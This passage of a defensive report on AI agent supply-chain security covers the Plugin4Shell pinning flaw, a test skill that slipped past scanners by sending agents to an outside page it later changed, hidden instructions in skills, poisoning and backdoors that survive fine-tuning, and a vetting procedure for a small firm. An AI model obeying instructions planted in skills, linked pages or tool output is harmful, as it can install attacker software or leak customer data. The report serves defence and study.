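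The marketplace could be entirely honest. An attacker needed control of the plugin's own repository, which, as Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out, could come from a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of ownership. Digital Matters compared AIR's claims with the companies' public pages in late September:

| Agent | Fix | Public confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released in June | Release notes don't mention it |
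| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0 | Changelog lists a check of pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching entry in the changelog |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another tool |

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code. After downloading a plugin, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if the identifier differs from the pinned one.

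AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that checks plugins and skills. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company had just raised that amount. In the announcement, AIR says that customers of its own marketplace were safe. OpenAI's changelog supports the main finding, but some of the surrounding claims are too strong. For example, AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although attackers had tampered with the Amazon Q extension and postmark-mcp a year earlier.

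AIR's headline also refers to millions of affected agents. But AIR itself reports that GitHub rejects the kind of name required for the attack on three of the four agents, so those three were exposed only through plugins hosted elsewhere. The Gemini CLI attack used a different name that GitHub's rule doesn't block.

Until Copilot has a fix, its users can reduce the risk by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub. Digital Matters also advises organisations to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

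A working pin keeps a component unchanged, whether it is good or bad, and covers only the files in the pinned commit. If one of those files contains an instruction for an agent to read a web page, the page's owner can still change its content at any time.

### Scanners and marketplace review

AIR demonstrated this weakness in June 2026 with a harmless test skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and then designed a web page. The skill passed every skill scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR put it in a popular marketplace, promoted it with an Instagram advertisement and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only the user's email address.

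In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the story against GitHub records, where the skill, the request to add it and the review were still visible in September. The skill contained no malicious code, but it told the agent to follow the installation instructions on an outside page, supposedly the documentation for a Google design tool. The address looked plausible, but AIR owned it and replaced the page after the review.

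GitHub's records can confirm how the skill got in, but not how many agents ran it. The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR.

A better malware scanner would not have caught this, because neither the skill nor the page contained anything malicious at the time of the scan. Checking who owned the address would have worked, since Google's tool has a different one. A more general solution is to copy any outside instructions into the skill before the review, pin them with everything else, and stop the agent from installing software based only on a web page's instructions. Hoppe advises people to write their own skills.

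Links can become harmful even when the skill's author meant no harm. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes made-up addresses that people had used as examples in documentation and that later sent some visitors to scams. The security company Manifold found these addresses in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The sites hid the redirects from other visitors. Manifold observed them on Macs, so a scanner running on a different kind of machine might miss them.

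VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service that has analysed 35,878 skills, reports in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) that some malicious skills hide their instructions from reviewers too. Reviewers should read the exact text the model will receive instead of a formatted page, because formatting can hide characters and comments that still reach the model.

Even a perfect review applies only to the version the reviewer saw. The cloned skills that Zenity found turned malicious after gaining many downloads. AIR also reports that 925 skills were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents, though again these are the company's own figures. To prevent this, marketplaces would have to review every update, and users would have to install only reviewed versions.

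Scanners are still a cheap and useful defense against known malware and careless attackers. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, one scanner caught most of the malicious skills. But attackers can run the same scanners before they publish, so the skills that reach a marketplace may be harder to catch than those in a test set.

### Sandboxes and limited permissions

The controls described so far are used to decide whether a component is trustworthy. A sandbox limits the damage if that decision is wrong.

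Plugins often run without one. Red Hat (2026), in its advice on securing Claude Code plugins, warns that trust also extends from one component to the next. A skill can run a command that calls a script, and the script can contact an outside server, even though the user agreed only to the original installation. Red Hat also describes plugins that users install from the latest code in a repository without pinning a version, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

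In August 2026, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and others published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers so that one plugin works in several agents. A security team can then review one package instead of several, but a compromised package can reach more agents. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes settings that let administrators block particular plugins, limit installation to approved marketplaces, and approve MCP servers by address, command or name. Approval by name alone would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which used the name a Postmark customer would expect.

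In November, GitHub added a setting, off by default, that blocks skills, MCP servers and other add-ons unless they come through a plugin or from an administrator. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* points out that the setting doesn't limit where the plugins come from, so administrators also need the marketplace restriction. The setting also doesn't cover VS Code extensions, so it would not have stopped the tampered Amazon Q extension.

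Another new feature sends a record of Copilot's activity, including prompts, responses and tool calls, to a Microsoft monitoring service. This record helps investigators find out what a plugin did, but KBY Technologies notes that prompts can contain customer data and passwords, which makes the record sensitive. An attacker used passwords left in Cursor's stored traces to get into some of its staff's online tools.

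Limited permissions protect a live agent regardless of what the model has learned, but they give much less protection during training. A sandbox would not block a misleading sentence from the order-lookup tool, because the tool is supposed to return text.

### Waiting before an update

Many malicious releases last only hours before someone notices them. A developer can avoid these by refusing any version that is less than, say, two weeks old. The incidents described earlier show what such a rule would have prevented:

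| Incident | Time before removal or discovery | One-day wait | Two-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to about three hours | Would have helped | Would have helped |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Less than three hours | Would have helped | Would have helped |
| postmark-mcp | Eight days | Too short | Would have helped |
| AIR's test skill | No new version; only the linked page changed | No effect | No effect |

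The October row shows the value of waiting most clearly. Signatures and provenance gave no sign of a problem with that release, but waiting overnight would have avoided it.

In the Cursor incident, the attacker put altered copies in Cursor's download cache, so a rule based on a version's original publication date might have treated them as old and safe. Comparing each copy with Anthropic's original would have been more reliable.

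Waiting only works if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. It also leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched for longer, so security fixes should be installed sooner. That exception is hard to apply when a fix isn't announced. Claude Code's fix for Plugin4Shell arrived in June, three months before AIR made the flaw public, and the release notes didn't mention it. A developer who installed only announced security fixes would have missed it, while one who installed every update after two weeks would have had it by early July.

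### How the official advice compares

The Australian-led guidance dates from October 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI's paper from June 2025, and the report by Plexal and the Oxford centre from March 2026. All three therefore came before Miasma and Plugin4Shell. They agree on the basics but differ in emphasis:

| Subject | Australian Signals Directorate | Coalition for Secure AI | Plexal and the Oxford centre |
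|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Keep an SBOM; AI versions are still emerging | Record every data source, processing step and mixing proportion | Use AI bills of materials |
| Integrity | Use checksums and signatures, which cover changes only after publication | Pin code by hash; sign checkpoints and verify them before the next training stage | Verify models cryptographically |
| Suppliers | Put security duties and shared responsibilities in contracts | Document the origin of pretrained components | Test what you buy; set security requirements for services |
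| Monitoring | Check live models against expected results | Learn which software calls are normal and flag others | Monitor continuously; block known triggers |

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper is the most useful to someone running a training pipeline. Signing each checkpoint, for example, would reveal whether an intruder had swapped in altered weights between two stages, as long as the signing key was on a different machine. The paper's idea of profiling software calls could detect a model-serving program that opened an unfamiliar network connection, but it would not detect an agent that misused a tool it routinely called.

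The Australian guidance is clearer about its limits, warning that the effectiveness of many new security tools can be hard to verify and that buying from reputable sources doesn't remove all risk. But it suggests that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, and in Hu and colleagues' largest model, the first round of such fine-tuning made the backdoor much more active. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on these methods to clean a suspect model.

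The guidance also cites research in which about 25% of organisations said they had suffered data poisoning. The true share could be higher, because poisoning is difficult to detect and some victims may have missed it, or lower, because some organisations may have counted ordinary bad data.

Plexal and the Oxford centre best explain why buyers struggle to vet suppliers. Suppliers reveal little about their own security, and buyers have no agreed measures for comparing them. Of the organisations in their workshop, 28% had changed suppliers over trust or compliance problems, but that is only about five of 18 survey responses. Their advice to block known triggers is sound but rarely applies, because buyers seldom know the trigger.

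### European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. Article 25 requires these providers to agree in writing with suppliers of tools and components on the information and technical access the providers need to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from the Article 25 requirement unless they supply a general-purpose model.

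The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Providers should check the consolidated text for the date that now applies.

The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must take care when they include third-party components, including open-source ones, and must produce an SBOM. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

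The SBOM needs to list at least the top-level dependencies, the packages that the product uses directly. Many people at risk from LiteLLM in March had it only because another package required it, so an SBOM that met only this minimum could have omitted it.

Neither law would directly help the bicycle firm much. An agent that answers questions about orders is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the firm sells bicycles, not software. The firm might benefit indirectly if its suppliers have to report flaws and document their components. But a vendor that offers its tool only as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the firm should put the requirements it needs in the contract.

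### A vetting procedure for the bicycle firm

The firm needs three people for this: the builder who develops the agent, a reviewer who doesn't work on it, and a manager. In a very small company, the reviewer could be a contractor hired for a few days. The firm should finish each step before starting the next.

| Step | Who | Stop if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before acquisition** | | | |
| 1. List every component, what it can read or change, and the outside addresses it uses | Builder | Nobody can say who publishes or runs a component | Judgment |
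| 2. Compare publisher, checksum and chat template with the original developer's own site | Reviewer | Anything differs without a good explanation | Evidence from incidents and template experiments |
| 3. Agree in writing that the tool's vendor will keep logs and report break-ins promptly | Manager | The vendor refuses | Judgment |
| 4. Run each component in a sandbox with invented customers and fake passwords | Builder | It contacts an unlisted address or opens unrelated files | Incidents show such behaviour; whether a short trial reveals it is judgment |
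| **Before training** | | | |
| 5. Install pinned packages, checked by hash, on a machine with no unnecessary passwords | Builder | A hash doesn't match | Evidence from the LiteLLM attacks |
| 6. Pass only a delivery status and date from the order-lookup tool to the teacher | Builder | The tool returns anything else | Judgment, based on how the attack works |
| 7. Check the inputs of every tool call in the traces, run the data screens and read a random sample | Reviewer | A call contains anything except an order number | Experiments show that screens miss a lot; the rule about inputs is judgment |
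| 8. Store the training file's hash on another system and check it just before training | Builder | The file has changed | Judgment; no known incident has tested it |
| **Before release** | | | |
| 9. Compare the model with one trained without the outside data, using the real prompt, tool and agent framework | Reviewer | The model behaves worse than repeated runs would explain | Evidence for realistic tests; they still miss unknown triggers |
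| 10. Limit the agent to the logged-in customer's orders and block other connections | Builder, then reviewer | A test customer can get someone else's details | Follows from the design, whatever the model has learned |
| 11. Practise going back to the previous model | Builder | The old version doesn't work | Judgment |
| **At each update** | | | |
| 12. Wait two weeks, except for urgent security fixes, then repeat the steps that the change affects | Reviewer | Anyone has reported a problem with the version | Evidence for waiting; the length is judgment |
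| 13. Look up a few test orders every day and compare the results with the shop's records | Builder | The tool returns a wrong date or unexpected text | Judgment |

Step 6 would prevent the attack through the order-lookup tool described earlier. A short program between the tool and the teacher accepts only one of a few fixed statuses, such as "shipped", and a date in a fixed format, so an added sentence wouldn't reach the teacher. An intruder could still return false dates, but couldn't give the teacher instructions. The program should stay in place when the agent goes live. This method doesn't suit tools that have to return free text, such as a customer's email or a courier's notes.

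Step 7 is a second chance to catch the same attack. A proper lookup needs only an order number, so a simple rule can reject any trace in which the teacher attached the customer's name and address. Such rules are easy to write because customer-service agents use few tools in predictable ways. They would be much harder to write for a coding agent, which can run almost any command.

The firm also trains on its agent's live conversations every few months. Customers can write anything in them, so each new batch has to go through steps 7 to 11 even if no supplier has changed anything.

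The daily check in step 13 covers changes the vendor makes to its server without telling anyone, which ordinary update rules don't cover. It would catch an intruder who altered every response. But an intruder who recognized a few repeated test orders could leave those alone and avoid detection, so the builder should use different orders each day.

If the firm can't afford all of this, it should start with steps 5, 6 and 10. These take a few days of programming, need no specialist knowledge of AI, and don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Comparison runs are more expensive and can come later, unless the outside data is a large part of the training set.

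The builder should need the manager's approval to waive a stop. The manager may be right to allow an exception when the firm needs a fix quickly and a two-week wait seems excessive, but should record the reason and set a date for the normal rule to return. LiteLLM had made such an exception to its approval rule in the week of the October attack.
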